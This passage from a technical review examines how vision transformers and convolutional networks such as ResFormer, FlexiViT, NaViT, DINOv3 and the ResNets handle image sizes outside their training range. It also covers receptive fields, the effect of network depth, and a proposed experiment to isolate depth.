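With ordinary learned embeddings, networks trained on all three sizes were more accurate than networks trained only at the size being tested, by 4.0 points at 128 pixels, 2.5 at 160 and 1.4 at 224. Switching to ResFormer's embeddings added only another 0.7 to 0.9 points. Giving each training size its own set of learned embeddings made almost no difference, so interpolating the embeddings works well enough for sizes that occur in training.

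The choice of position embedding has a larger effect at image sizes outside the training range. Networks with interpolated learned or relative embeddings clearly lost accuracy at large unseen sizes, even after varied-size training. Networks with either the global or the local part of ResFormer's position embedding lost accuracy slowly, and those with both did best.

### How far the benefit extends

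ResFormer's advantage over single-size training grows above the training range, from 1.3 points at 224 pixels to 3.2 at 448 and 7.5 at 640. Convolutional networks trained on images of 96 to 224 pixels instead lost their advantage over single-size training as the test size grew. Below ResFormer's training range, at 96 pixels, the varied-size version scored 73.6%. The fairest comparison is with a ResFormer trained only at 128 pixels, which scored 70.3%.

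The number of tokens may explain the difference from convolutional networks. A transformer trained only at 224 pixels always receives 196 tokens during training and may come to depend on that number. ResFormer receives 64, 100 or 196, so it can't depend on one number. None of the experiments tests this explanation directly.

The benefit has a limit. The small ResFormer's accuracy fell to 72.5% at 1,024 pixels, 4.6 times its largest training size. A version trained on sizes up to 384 pixels, for which 1,024 is only 2.7 times the largest training size, scored 82.6% at 1,024, just 1.3 points less than at 512. These few results suggest that ResFormer keeps most of its accuracy up to roughly three times its largest training size, but they don't establish a general rule.

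### How much comes from the extra copies?

ResFormer processes three copies of every picture in each training step, and a cheaper version used only one size per batch, as MixSize does. The table compares them at the three training sizes:

| Training method | 128 | 160 | 224 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate networks, each trained at one size | 75.47% | 78.06% | 80.83% |
| One size per batch | 75.70% | 78.31% | 80.32% |
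| Three copies, no consistency loss | 77.72% | 79.66% | 81.77% |
| Three copies with consistency loss | 78.24% | 80.39% | 82.16% |

Training one network with one size per batch gives about the same accuracy as the three specialised networks it replaces. In Tian and colleagues' table, accuracy rises slightly at 128 and 160 pixels and falls by 0.5 points at 224, although they describe the result as worse than single-size training. Most of the gain over the specialised networks appears only when the network processes all three copies of an image together, and the consistency loss adds 0.4 to 0.7 points.

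Three copies contain 64 + 100 + 196 = 360 tokens, about 1.8 times as many as one 224-pixel copy, so the extra computation could explain part of the gain. When the researchers shortened ResFormer's training from 300 to 200 epochs, which made the training times similar, it still beat the single-size version by 0.8 points at 224 pixels. They tested the model trained for 200 epochs only at the three training sizes, so its accuracy on larger or smaller images is unknown.

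### Random patch sizes

Changing the patch size varies the number of tokens without changing the image. In *FlexiViT*, Beyer, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) kept every training image at 240×240 pixels and drew a patch size between 8 and 48 pixels at each step, so an image could produce from 25 to 900 tokens. A dog 80 pixels wide spans about 10 patches at the smallest patch size and fewer than 2 at the largest, but its size in pixels and the detail in the image stay the same.

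The network in *FlexiViT* stores one set of 32×32 patch weights and one 7×7 grid of position embeddings, and resizes both to fit the current patch size. With ordinary resizing of the weights, doubling a patch's width and height makes the weighted sum of its pixels about four times as large, because the patch has four times as many pixels. *FlexiViT* corrects for this with linear algebra.

Let x be the pixels of a patch, w its original weights, and B the matrix that enlarges the patch to Bx. The new weights are

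ŵ = B(BᵀB)⁻¹w.

The enlarged patch then gives the same total as the original:

(Bx)ᵀŵ = xᵀBᵀB(BᵀB)⁻¹w = xᵀw.

The match is exact when patches grow and approximate when they shrink. Beyer and colleagues tested it on an existing transformer with 8-pixel patches, resizing the pictures and patches together to keep the number of tokens at 784. Accuracy stayed nearly constant for larger pictures and fell gradually for smaller ones. Enlarging a picture therefore need not reduce a transformer's accuracy if the number of tokens and their contents stay the same.

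Standard transformers quickly lost accuracy when the patch size changed. One FlexiViT matched networks trained with 16-pixel and 30-pixel patches when each was tested at its own patch size, and it was much more accurate than they were at other patch sizes. It stayed flexible after fine-tuning at one patch size. Fine-tuned with an 8×8 grid of patches, it scored 81.8% on ImageNet with that grid and 85.3% with a 24×24 grid. A standard network fine-tuned the same way lost accuracy on other grids.

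The earlier training had included both grids, so this isn't extrapolation in the usual sense. The strongest FlexiViT also started from the weights of an accurate network with 8-pixel patches and learned to imitate its predictions, which improved accuracy most when there were few tokens. FlexiViT shows that one network can work with very different numbers of tokens, but not how well it handles small pictures. As the paper points out, changing the patch size alters only the model, whereas changing the picture's size can remove information.

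### Pictures in their own proportions

*Patch n' Pack* (Dehghani, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) introduced NaViT, which trains on pictures of varied sizes and shapes. It keeps their original aspect ratios and packs patches from several pictures into one sequence. With 16-pixel patches, for example, a 384×224 video frame gives 24 × 14 = 336 tokens, a 224×224 photograph gives 196 and a 128×96 thumbnail gives 48. Together they fill a sequence of 580 tokens, and a mask prevents patches from exchanging information with other pictures. Packing avoids the need to stretch pictures, which distorts them, or pad them with blank pixels.

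Factorised position embeddings suit this design. The video frame needs 24 column vectors and 14 row vectors, which a portrait picture can reuse in other combinations. A grid of learned embeddings would need a separate vector for every combination of row and column.

Factorised embeddings alone don't make a network tolerant of size changes. When Fuller and colleagues trained networks only on square 224-pixel pictures, factorised embeddings did worse than ordinary learned embeddings at 448 pixels and above. Rows and columns beyond the 14th had no trained vectors, so the researchers had to interpolate. Training on many sizes and shapes lets the network learn those vectors, which is probably why the scheme is useful in NaViT.

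### Flexible encoders since 2025

Recent general-purpose encoders combine several of these ideas. The variable-shape version of SigLIP 2 (2025) accepts different numbers of tokens, as FlexiViT does, and roughly preserves each picture's proportions, as NaViT does. DINOv3 (2025) uses rotary embeddings and randomly rescales the position coordinates during training, a technique called *jittering*, so the network learns from many different spacings between patches. Its last training phase, called high-resolution adaptation, uses larger pictures of mixed sizes.

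An encoder that works at many sizes won't necessarily classify better at larger ones. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DinoDental*, tested DINOv3 on dental X-rays at four input sizes. They kept the encoder frozen and trained a linear classifier on its features. The table gives results for the base and large versions of DINOv3 on three collections. The wisdom-tooth scores are accuracies, and the others are mean average precision:

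| Collection and encoder | 224 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom teeth, base | 78.03 | 79.17 | 80.68 | 80.30 |
| Wisdom teeth, large | 76.52 | 78.03 | 79.17 | 79.17 |
| OralXrays-9, base | 78.16 | 79.79 | 79.47 | 78.93 |
| OralXrays-9, large | 78.79 | 80.22 | 80.52 | 79.49 |
| ADCD, base | 63.51 | 64.05 | 64.50 | 64.24 |
| ADCD, large | 70.38 | 62.87 | 63.10 | 63.82 |

Scores usually rise by 1 to 3 points between 224 pixels and a middle size, then level off or fall slightly. The large encoder is an exception on ADCD, where it scores best at the smallest size. Many of the differences are too small to interpret. The wisdom-tooth test set has about 264 pictures, a fifth of the collection's 1,317, so the sampling error on an accuracy near 78% is about 2.5 points.

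The overall pattern is still plausible. A small picture already shows whether a wisdom tooth is present, so more pixels add little useful information, but they can help a model find small areas of decay. When Tang and colleagues used the small version of DINOv3 to locate decay, its average precision rose from 10.8 at 512 pixels to 38.2 at 1,280.

Fine-tuning the encoder also affected classification accuracy far more than input size did. At 512 pixels, it raised the large version's accuracy on the wisdom-tooth task from 78.0% to 91.7%.

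The researchers appear to have trained a new linear classifier for each input size, so these results don't measure what happens when training and test sizes differ. The setup is closer to that of the retuned ResNet-50 networks than to that of the unchanged ones. The benchmark shows that larger inputs can fail to help even after the last layer has adapted to them.

### When one pixel changes the layout

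Many vision-language models use a picture's height and width to choose its patch grid or divide it into tiles. The number of patches or tiles must be whole, so one extra pixel can change the layout of the entire input. ResNet-50 has a milder version of this problem at 257 pixels, where its final feature map gains a row and a column.

In *Reading Right, Answering Wrong*, Lin, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied these boundaries in seven models. For each picture and question, they made two versions of the picture that differed by one pixel in height or width and fell on opposite sides of a boundary. They also made a nearby control pair that differed by one pixel but had the same layout. They counted how often the answer switched between right and wrong within each pair.

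On average, crossing a boundary caused switches 5.59 percentage points more often than the control change did. The difference was smallest for questions about everyday photographs (3.8 points) and largest for questions about scanned documents (7.3 points). The average falls to about 4.9 points without two InternVL models that had only 22 to 95 pictures per task.

A one-pixel resize also alters the pixels slightly, so Lin and colleagues separated the effects of the layout and the picture in four models. Changing only the layout caused 3.6 to 7.9 points more switches than changing only the picture. Most of the instability at a boundary therefore seems to come from the layout.

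Such switches go in both directions and can leave average accuracy almost unchanged, so a measure such as retention, which compares average accuracies, wouldn't capture much of this instability. When the researchers gave both pictures in a pair the layout with more tokens or tiles, disagreement fell by 4 to 7 points in all four models. Accuracy rose by 3.0 points in MiniCPM-V-4.5 and 2.0 in LLaVA-NeXT, but only 0.7 in InternVL3, and it didn't improve in Qwen3-VL.

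### Where the wrong answers come from

The visual tokens behind a wrong answer often still contain the information needed for the right one. Lin and colleagues examined 300 errors that disappeared when they changed the layout but not the picture. In 178 of them (59%), the model could correctly transcribe the relevant text from those tokens once a prompt told it what to read.

An experiment with LLaVA-NeXT suggests that the original answer was wrong because the model relied less on the relevant part of the picture. The researchers blocked the language model's attention to the region that contained the answer, and subtracted the effect of blocking an equal number of other tokens. Blocking changed the answer in 82.1% of cases with the layout that had given a correct answer, but in only 38.5% with the layout that had given a wrong one. When the prompt specified what to read, blocking had a similar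 effect with both layouts (71.8% and 74.4%).

More explicit prompts recovered the correct answer in 173 of the 178 readable cases. This is better evidence about the cause of the errors than about a practical remedy, because the researchers counted a case as recovered if any of several prompts worked. Some prompts used human annotations to point to the right field, and the last 26 recoveries came from a step that could use the reference answers to choose among the model's transcriptions.

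Padding also changes an image's layout without changing its content. Res-Bench, a benchmark that tests vision-language models over a range of resolutions, found that padding can change accuracy even though, as Lin and colleagues note, it adds no information. That fits with the shift in DINOv3-L's features when researchers pasted the same object onto larger blank canvases.

These findings show that a model can accept pictures of almost any size and still give different answers for nearly identical ones. They are much weaker evidence of how much accuracy an image classifier would lose. A classifier usually computes its class scores directly from the encoder's features, without interpreting a question or generating text, so it can't fail in the way the guided-reading experiment revealed. Many classifiers also resize every picture to one fixed array, which removes the layout boundaries. The closest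 equivalent test for a flexible classifier would keep the picture fixed, change only the patch grid, and count how often the predicted label changes.

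## Whether depth changes behaviour outside the training range

The depth of a network is the number of layers with weights between the image and the class scores, such as 18 in ResNet-18 and 50 in ResNet-50. Deeper networks might handle unfamiliar image sizes better, because extra layers usually enlarge the receptive field, which helps a network take in objects that appear larger than in training. But they might also handle them worse, because each layer works on the output of the one before it, so a mismatch in the early layers could grow in later ones. A deeper network can also fit its training images more closely, including how many pixels fur or wheels span, which might make it less accurate at other sizes.

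### How much depth adds to the receptive field

For a plain stack of layers, the receptive field follows from the filter widths and strides. Let k_l be the width of the filters in layer l, and s_l its stride, the number of positions a filter moves at each step. Starting from r_0 = 1, the receptive field of layer l is

r_l = r_(l−1) + (k_l − 1) × s_1 × s_2 × … × s_(l−1).

The product of the strides is the distance, in input pixels, between neighbouring positions in the map that layer l receives. A 3×3 filter extends one position further on each side, so it adds twice that distance to the width of the receptive field.

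*Should You Go Deeper?* (Richter, Schöning and colleagues, 2021) uses this formula. *Size Matters*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, has k − 2 instead of k − 1. That must be a slip, because with k − 2 a single 3×3 filter would cover only 2 pixels, and the earlier paper's own figure of 252 pixels for VGG19 requires k − 1.

ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 make a good example because they have the same strides and the same kind of block. Both begin with a 7×7 filter with stride 2 and a 3×3 pooling step with stride 2, which give a field of 1 + 6 + 4 = 11 pixels. Neighbouring positions are then 4 pixels apart, so each 3×3 layer in the next stage adds 8 pixels. Later stages each begin with another halving, which doubles the growth of the layers after it:

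| Stage | Pixels added per layer | ResNet-18: layers | ResNet-18: field | ResNet-34: layers | ResNet-34: field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening layers | – | – | 11 | – | 11 |
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 43 | 6 | 59 |
| 2 | 8, then 16 | 4 | 99 | 8 | 179 |
| 3 | 16, then 32 | 4 | 211 | 12 | 547 |
| 4 | 32, then 64 | 4 | 435 | 6 | 899 |

Sixteen extra layers roughly double the field, from 435 to 899 pixels. (*Size Matters* gives 413 for ResNet-18, which doesn't match the recursion.)

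A deeper network doesn't always have a larger receptive field. Each block of ResNet-50 has one 3×3 layer and two 1×1 layers, and the 1×1 layers don't enlarge the field. ResNet-50 has 16 of these blocks, while ResNet-18 has 8 blocks with two 3×3 layers each, so the total number of 3×3 layers in the blocks is 16 in both networks. In PyTorch's version, ResNet-50 has a receptive field of 427 pixels, slightly smaller than ResNet-18's, so comparing these two networks is almost no help in studying the effect of receptive field size.

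The formula also gives only an upper limit on the size of the region that influences a unit. *Receptive Field Refinement for Convolutional Neural Networks Reliably Improves Predictive Performance* (2022) cites an earlier experiment in which that region was substantially smaller than the formal receptive field.

### Which layers contribute at a given size

Richter and colleagues used *probe classifiers* to find which layers contribute to classification. A probe is a simple classifier trained on the output of one layer of an already trained network. If the probe on layer 7 is more accurate than the probe on layer 6, layer 7 has made the correct class easier to identify.

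In a VGG16 trained on 32-pixel CIFAR-10 pictures, the probes improve up to the seventh convolutional layer and then stall. The receptive fields of the first seven layers are 3, 5, 10, 14, 24, 32 and 40 pixels. The eighth is therefore the first convolutional layer whose input already covers more than the whole picture, and the researchers call it the *border layer*. This layer and the five after it can't take in any new part of the picture. They mostly spread the existing answer across positions, until a probe on any single position of the final map does about as well as one on the average of all positions.

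The same rule predicted where probe accuracy stopped improving in VGG networks with 11, 13 and 19 layers. It also held when Richter and colleagues switched to TinyImageNet, which has 200 categories, at the same 32-pixel size. Skip connections complicate the calculation because they carry information from small receptive fields past intermediate layers. In ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, accuracy stopped improving at a later border layer, which the researchers located using the smallest receptive field reaching each layer instead of the largest.

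Probes also help explain why ResNet-18 has a preferred input size on CIFAR-10. When Richter and colleagues trained it on the original 32-pixel pictures, only about the first two thirds of the layers substantially improved probe accuracy. At 1,024 pixels, the first half of the layers added little. The improvement was spread most evenly across the layers at 224 pixels, where the network's accuracy was highest. VGG16 showed the same pattern, with its highest accuracy at 160 pixels. The researchers tried only a few sizes per network, so these preferred sizes are approximate.

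### When extra layers reduce accuracy

Layers past the border can lower accuracy as well as waste computation. In the follow-up, Richter and colleagues replaced the border layer and everything after it with a simple classifier and trained each shortened network ten times. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose in every network they tested.

They also compared ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 in two versions. The standard version has the large receptive fields calculated above. The other drops two early halvings, which shrinks every field to about a quarter:

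| Version, trained and tested at 32 pixels | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.61% | 82.76% |
| Two halvings removed | 91.95% | 92.21% |

The deeper network is 1.9 points worse in the standard version and 0.3 points better in the other. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test pictures, so the sampling error on each figure is about 0.3 to 0.4 points and the smaller difference may be due to chance. The effect of depth evidently depends on whether the receptive fields suit the pictures. However, removing the halvings keeps the feature maps larger, which raised ResNet-18's computation per picture from 0.04 to 0.56 billion operations.

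This is one of the few comparisons in which almost nothing but depth changes, but each network was tested at the size it was trained on, so the results don't show how depth affects accuracy outside the training range. Nor do they establish that a ResNet-34 trained at 224 pixels must do worse than a ResNet-18 on small test pictures. The useless layers in these experiments became useless through training on small pictures, whereas the same layers in a network trained at 224 pixels have learned to contribute. The probes don't measure how well those layers work on smaller pictures.

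A large enough receptive field doesn't guarantee that a network will handle unfamiliar sizes. Jansson and Lindeberg's eight-layer digit network has a calculated receptive field of 61 pixels, compared with 13 for its first four layers, and a fully connected layer then combines the outputs from all positions. The network still failed on sizes well outside its training range.

### ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 under one recipe

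Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 separately at several sizes with the same recipe, including random resized crop and 120 epochs. Part of the ResNet-18 grid follows:

| Test size | Trained at 96 | Trained at 160 | Trained at 224 | Trained at 384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 47.5% | 31.0% | 20.4% | 8.9% |
| 96 | 62.6% | 53.8% | 42.6% | 24.0% |
| 128 | 65.5% | 63.8% | 56.9% | 38.9% |
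| 224 | 58.9% | 70.7% | 71.0% | 63.8% |
| 256 | 54.7% | 70.7% | 71.9% | 67.3% |
| 384 | – | 67.0% | 71.9% | 73.2% |

It has the same general shape as the ResNet-50 grid from 2019, but the losses are steeper. The next table gives retention, measured against each network's accuracy at its own training size. It adds MobileNetV2, which has about as many layers as ResNet-50 but is much narrower:

| Trained at → tested at | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | ResNet-50 |
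|---|---|---|---|
| 224 → 64 | 28.7% | 29.4% | 41.6% |
| 224 → 96 | 60.0% | 60.8% | 71.1% |
| 224 → 128 | 80.1% | 81.2% | 86.6% |
| 96 → 64 | 75.9% | 73.6% | 83.7% |
| 96 → 224 | 94.1% | 90.5% | 100.5% |
| 96 → 256 | 87.4% | 82.1% | 97.5% |

ResNet-50 keeps more of its accuracy than ResNet-18 on pictures smaller or larger than its training size. Part of this difference could arise because small pictures are harder for ResNet-18 even when it is trained on them. Comparing each network with a copy trained at the test size accounts for this, and ResNet-50 still depends less on its training size. On 96-pixel pictures, the ResNet-18 trained at 224 pixels is 20.0 points behind the ResNet-18 trained at 96, while the gap for ResNet-50 is 15.8 points. On 224-pixel pictures, training at 96 pixels instead of 224 leaves ResNet-18 12.1 points behind and ResNet-50 6.2 points behind.

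Depth alone is unlikely to explain the pattern. MobileNetV2 has roughly three times as many layers as ResNet-18, but its retention is within about a point of ResNet-18's on reduced pictures when both train at 224 pixels, and worse on enlarged ones. Receptive fields don't explain the pattern either, since the recursion gives MobileNetV2 a field of 491 pixels, not far from those of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. MobileNetV2 does resemble ResNet-18 in accuracy, scoring 72.2% at 224 pixels, compared with 71.0% for ResNet-18 and 77.1% for ResNet-50.

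ResNet-50 also has wider layers than ResNet-18, a different kind of block and about twice as many weights, so this comparison can't show which of these differences matters. The training recipe has some influence too. The ResNet-50 that Touvron and colleagues trained at 224 pixels kept 38% of its accuracy at 64 pixels and 85% at 128, compared with 42% and 87% for the ResNet-50 here. Two models with the same architecture can therefore differ by three or four points at 64 pixels, though the gap between ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 is much larger.

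### Networks of different depth and similar accuracy

Networks that start from nearly the same accuracy allow a fairer comparison. Liu and colleagues tested VGG16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, a network with 121 layers in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier ones. All three score between 74.3% and 75.2% on full-size ImageNet pictures. The table gives the share of that accuracy each network retains on reduced pictures:

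| Picture | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels, enlarged to 224 | 19.3% | 26.1% | 28.3% |
| 64 pixels, enlarged to 224 | 59.4% | 65.5% | 69.0% |
| 128 pixels, enlarged to 224 | 90.6% | 91.6% | 93.0% |
| 128 pixels, fed directly | 86.4% | 86.0% | 85.4% |

Deeper networks retain more of their accuracy when the images are scaled back to 224 pixels before classification, so that mainly detail is missing. When the networks receive 128-pixel images directly (last row), the shallower networks retain more, but the differences shrink to one percentage point. This reversal suggests that depth does not make networks more tolerant of image size in general.

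Training on pictures with varied detail also removes the deeper networks' advantage on 32-pixel pictures. The three networks then score 50.0%, 47.1% and 49.5%, with ResNet-50 now last. Their training included that size, so this result applies only within the training range. The architectures also differ in far more than depth. VGG16 has 138 million weights in 16 layers and no skip connections, while DenseNet-121 has 8 million weights.

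### A survey of 20 finished models

In a broader comparison, *Image-Scale Robustness and Visual Recognition Performance* (September 2026), Kirupakaran tested 20 ImageNet classifiers from seven families, including five ResNets with 18 to 152 layers, at reduced image scales. The results also suggest that accuracy best predicts tolerance.

The *characteristic scale* S_c is the smallest relative scale at which a model's retention reaches a fixed threshold τ, where a scale of 1 is the reference size. A lower S_c means the model can handle smaller images. For example, a model with S_c = 0.5 keeps the required share of its accuracy on images half the reference width and height.

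S_c fell steadily with accuracy, with a correlation of −0.890 and a 95% interval from −0.961 to −0.776. The fitted line, with A for accuracy at the reference size, is

S_c = 1.639 − 1.282 × A.

A model with 70% accuracy would have a characteristic scale of 0.74, which is a picture about 166 pixels wide if the reference size is 224 pixels. At 80% accuracy, the scale would be 0.61, or about 137 pixels. The correlation held when any one model or any one family was removed.

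Accuracy alone accounted for 79.2% of the variation in S_c, and adding the number of weights raised this only to 79.3%. On its own, the number of weights accounted for 37.3%, apparently because larger models tend to be more accurate. But Kirupakaran didn't test the number of layers, and the number of weights is a poor stand-in for depth. VGG16, for example, has more weights than DenseNet-121 but fewer layers.

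The deviations from the fitted line are more relevant to depth, but the paper contradicts itself about what they mean. Kirupakaran defines a model's residual as its observed S_c minus the S_c that its accuracy predicts. A positive residual then means that the model needs larger pictures than expected, so it is less tolerant. The paper describes positive residuals as greater tolerance. The two readings lead to opposite conclusions about the ResNets:

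| Network | Residual | By the definition | By the paper's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | +0.022 | Less tolerant than expected | More tolerant than expected |
| ResNet-34 | +0.031 | Less tolerant than expected | More tolerant than expected |
| ResNet-152 | −0.038 | More tolerant than expected | Less tolerant than expected |

The definition is probably the better guide, because it agrees with the main finding that accurate models reach lower characteristic scales. By that definition, the deepest ResNet tolerates small pictures slightly better than expected from its accuracy, and the two shallowest slightly worse. But the deviations are only 5 to 9 pixels for a 224-pixel reference. Kirupakaran gives no value for τ and doesn't list the scales tested, so it is hard to tell whether differences this small mean anything.

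The survey is also limited as evidence about unfamiliar image sizes because it covers only reduction and doesn't specify whether the networks received the smaller images directly or enlarged back to the reference size. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, whether deeper networks had any advantage depended on that choice.

The correlation also doesn't show that raising a network's accuracy would make it more tolerant. Li and colleagues' longer training run raised ResNet-18's accuracy at 224 pixels by 1.6 points without changing its depth, but retention at 96 pixels rose only from 60.0% to 61.2%. ResNet-50 is 6 points more accurate than ResNet-18, and its retention is 11 points higher. At that rate, the longer training should have raised retention by nearly 3 points instead of 1.2. One pair of runs is weak evidence, but it suggests that ResNet-50's tolerance comes partly from its architecture.

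### Do mismatches grow from layer to layer?

The best evidence that depth can make a mismatch worse comes from CIFAR-10 experiments by Yu and colleagues. Adding small training pictures reduced a 110-layer network's accuracy far more than a 32-layer network's. With separate batch normalisation for each size, the small pictures improved the deeper network's accuracy, so the shared normalisation caused the damage, not depth as such. These accuracies are for 32-pixel pictures, a size on which all the networks had trained, so they don't show how depth affects accuracy outside the training range.

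Other measurements don't show error building up steadily with depth. In the block-by-block comparison by Liu and colleagues, features for small and large pictures differed more in the early blocks than in the middle ones. If every layer added to the error, the difference should have grown with depth. Kirupakaran also found almost no correlation (−0.003) between a model's characteristic scale and how stable its features are when images are shrunk. With 20 models, the 95% interval runs from −0.53 to 0.48, so a moderate relation in either direction remains possible.

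### Varied-size training at different depths

Varied-size training might help deep networks more, since they have more layers in which to learn patterns at several sizes, or less, since they already lose less. Li and colleagues applied their method to all three networks, training each on five sizes from 96 to 224 pixels. The table compares these networks outside that range with single-size networks trained at the nearest edge:

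| Test size and network | Single size | Five sizes | Gain | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 pixels, ResNet-18 | 47.5% | 51.3% | +3.8 | 7.3% |
| 64 pixels, MobileNetV2 | 46.2% | 50.4% | +4.3 | 7.9% |
| 64 pixels, ResNet-50 | 59.1% | 62.1% | +3.1 | 7.5% |
| 256 pixels, ResNet-18 | 71.9% | 73.0% | +1.1 | 3.8% |
| 256 pixels, MobileNetV2 | 73.0% | 73.3% | +0.2 | 0.8% |
| 256 pixels, ResNet-50 | 78.0% | 78.9% | +1.0 | 4.4% |

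At 64 pixels, the method removes almost the same share of errors from all three networks. ResNet-50 gains the fewest accuracy points, but it also had the fewest errors to correct. At 256 pixels, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 benefit about equally, while MobileNetV2, which is as deep as ResNet-50, gains almost nothing. These results don't suggest that depth determines how far the benefit extends.

Evidence above the training range is limited, because 256 pixels is only 14% larger than the largest training size and Li and colleagues don't report all three networks at larger sizes. The gains also include the effects of distillation, and without it MobileNetV2 had no advantage at 64 pixels. The researchers didn't repeat the test without distillation on the two ResNets, so plain varied-size training could affect shallow and deep networks differently.

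### An experiment that would isolate depth

None of these studies varies only depth, trains each network once on a single size and once on several, and tests all of them outside the training range. Such an experiment would have to separate the effect of depth from the effects of receptive field and accuracy.

The effect of depth could be tested by comparing ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 with a modified ResNet-34 in which 16 of the 3×3 layers are replaced by 1×1 layers (2, 4, 8 and 2 in the four stages). The modified network would still have 34 layers, but its receptive field would be 435 pixels, the same as ResNet-18's. Comparing it with ResNet-18 would show the effect of extra layers, and comparing it with the ordinary ResNet-34 would show the effect of a larger receptive field. Because 1×1 layers have fewer weights, a version with wider layers would help check whether the number of weights affects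 the results.

Each network would train once at 128 pixels, once at 320 and once on a range from 128 to 320, with the same crops and the same total computation. The tests would then include sizes well outside the range, such as 64, 96, 448 and 640 pixels. For a network of depth d and a test size t, the benefit of varied sizes is

B(d, t) = accuracy after training on the range − accuracy after training at its nearest edge.

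If B(34, t) and B(18, t) differ consistently at sizes outside the training range, depth changes how far the effect of varied-size training extends beyond that range. Training copies of the networks at each test size would show how much of any accuracy loss comes from the difficulty of the pictures themselves. To separate the effect of depth from that of accuracy, the researchers could also stop training the deeper network early, when its accuracy at the reference size matches the shallower network's.

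The difference between two values of B combines four accuracy figures. On ImageNet, each has a sampling error of about 0.2 points, so the difference could be off by about 0.4 points, before counting variation between training runs. The gains of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 at 64 pixels differ by only 0.8 points, and detecting a difference that small would take several training runs for every combination of depth and training sizes.
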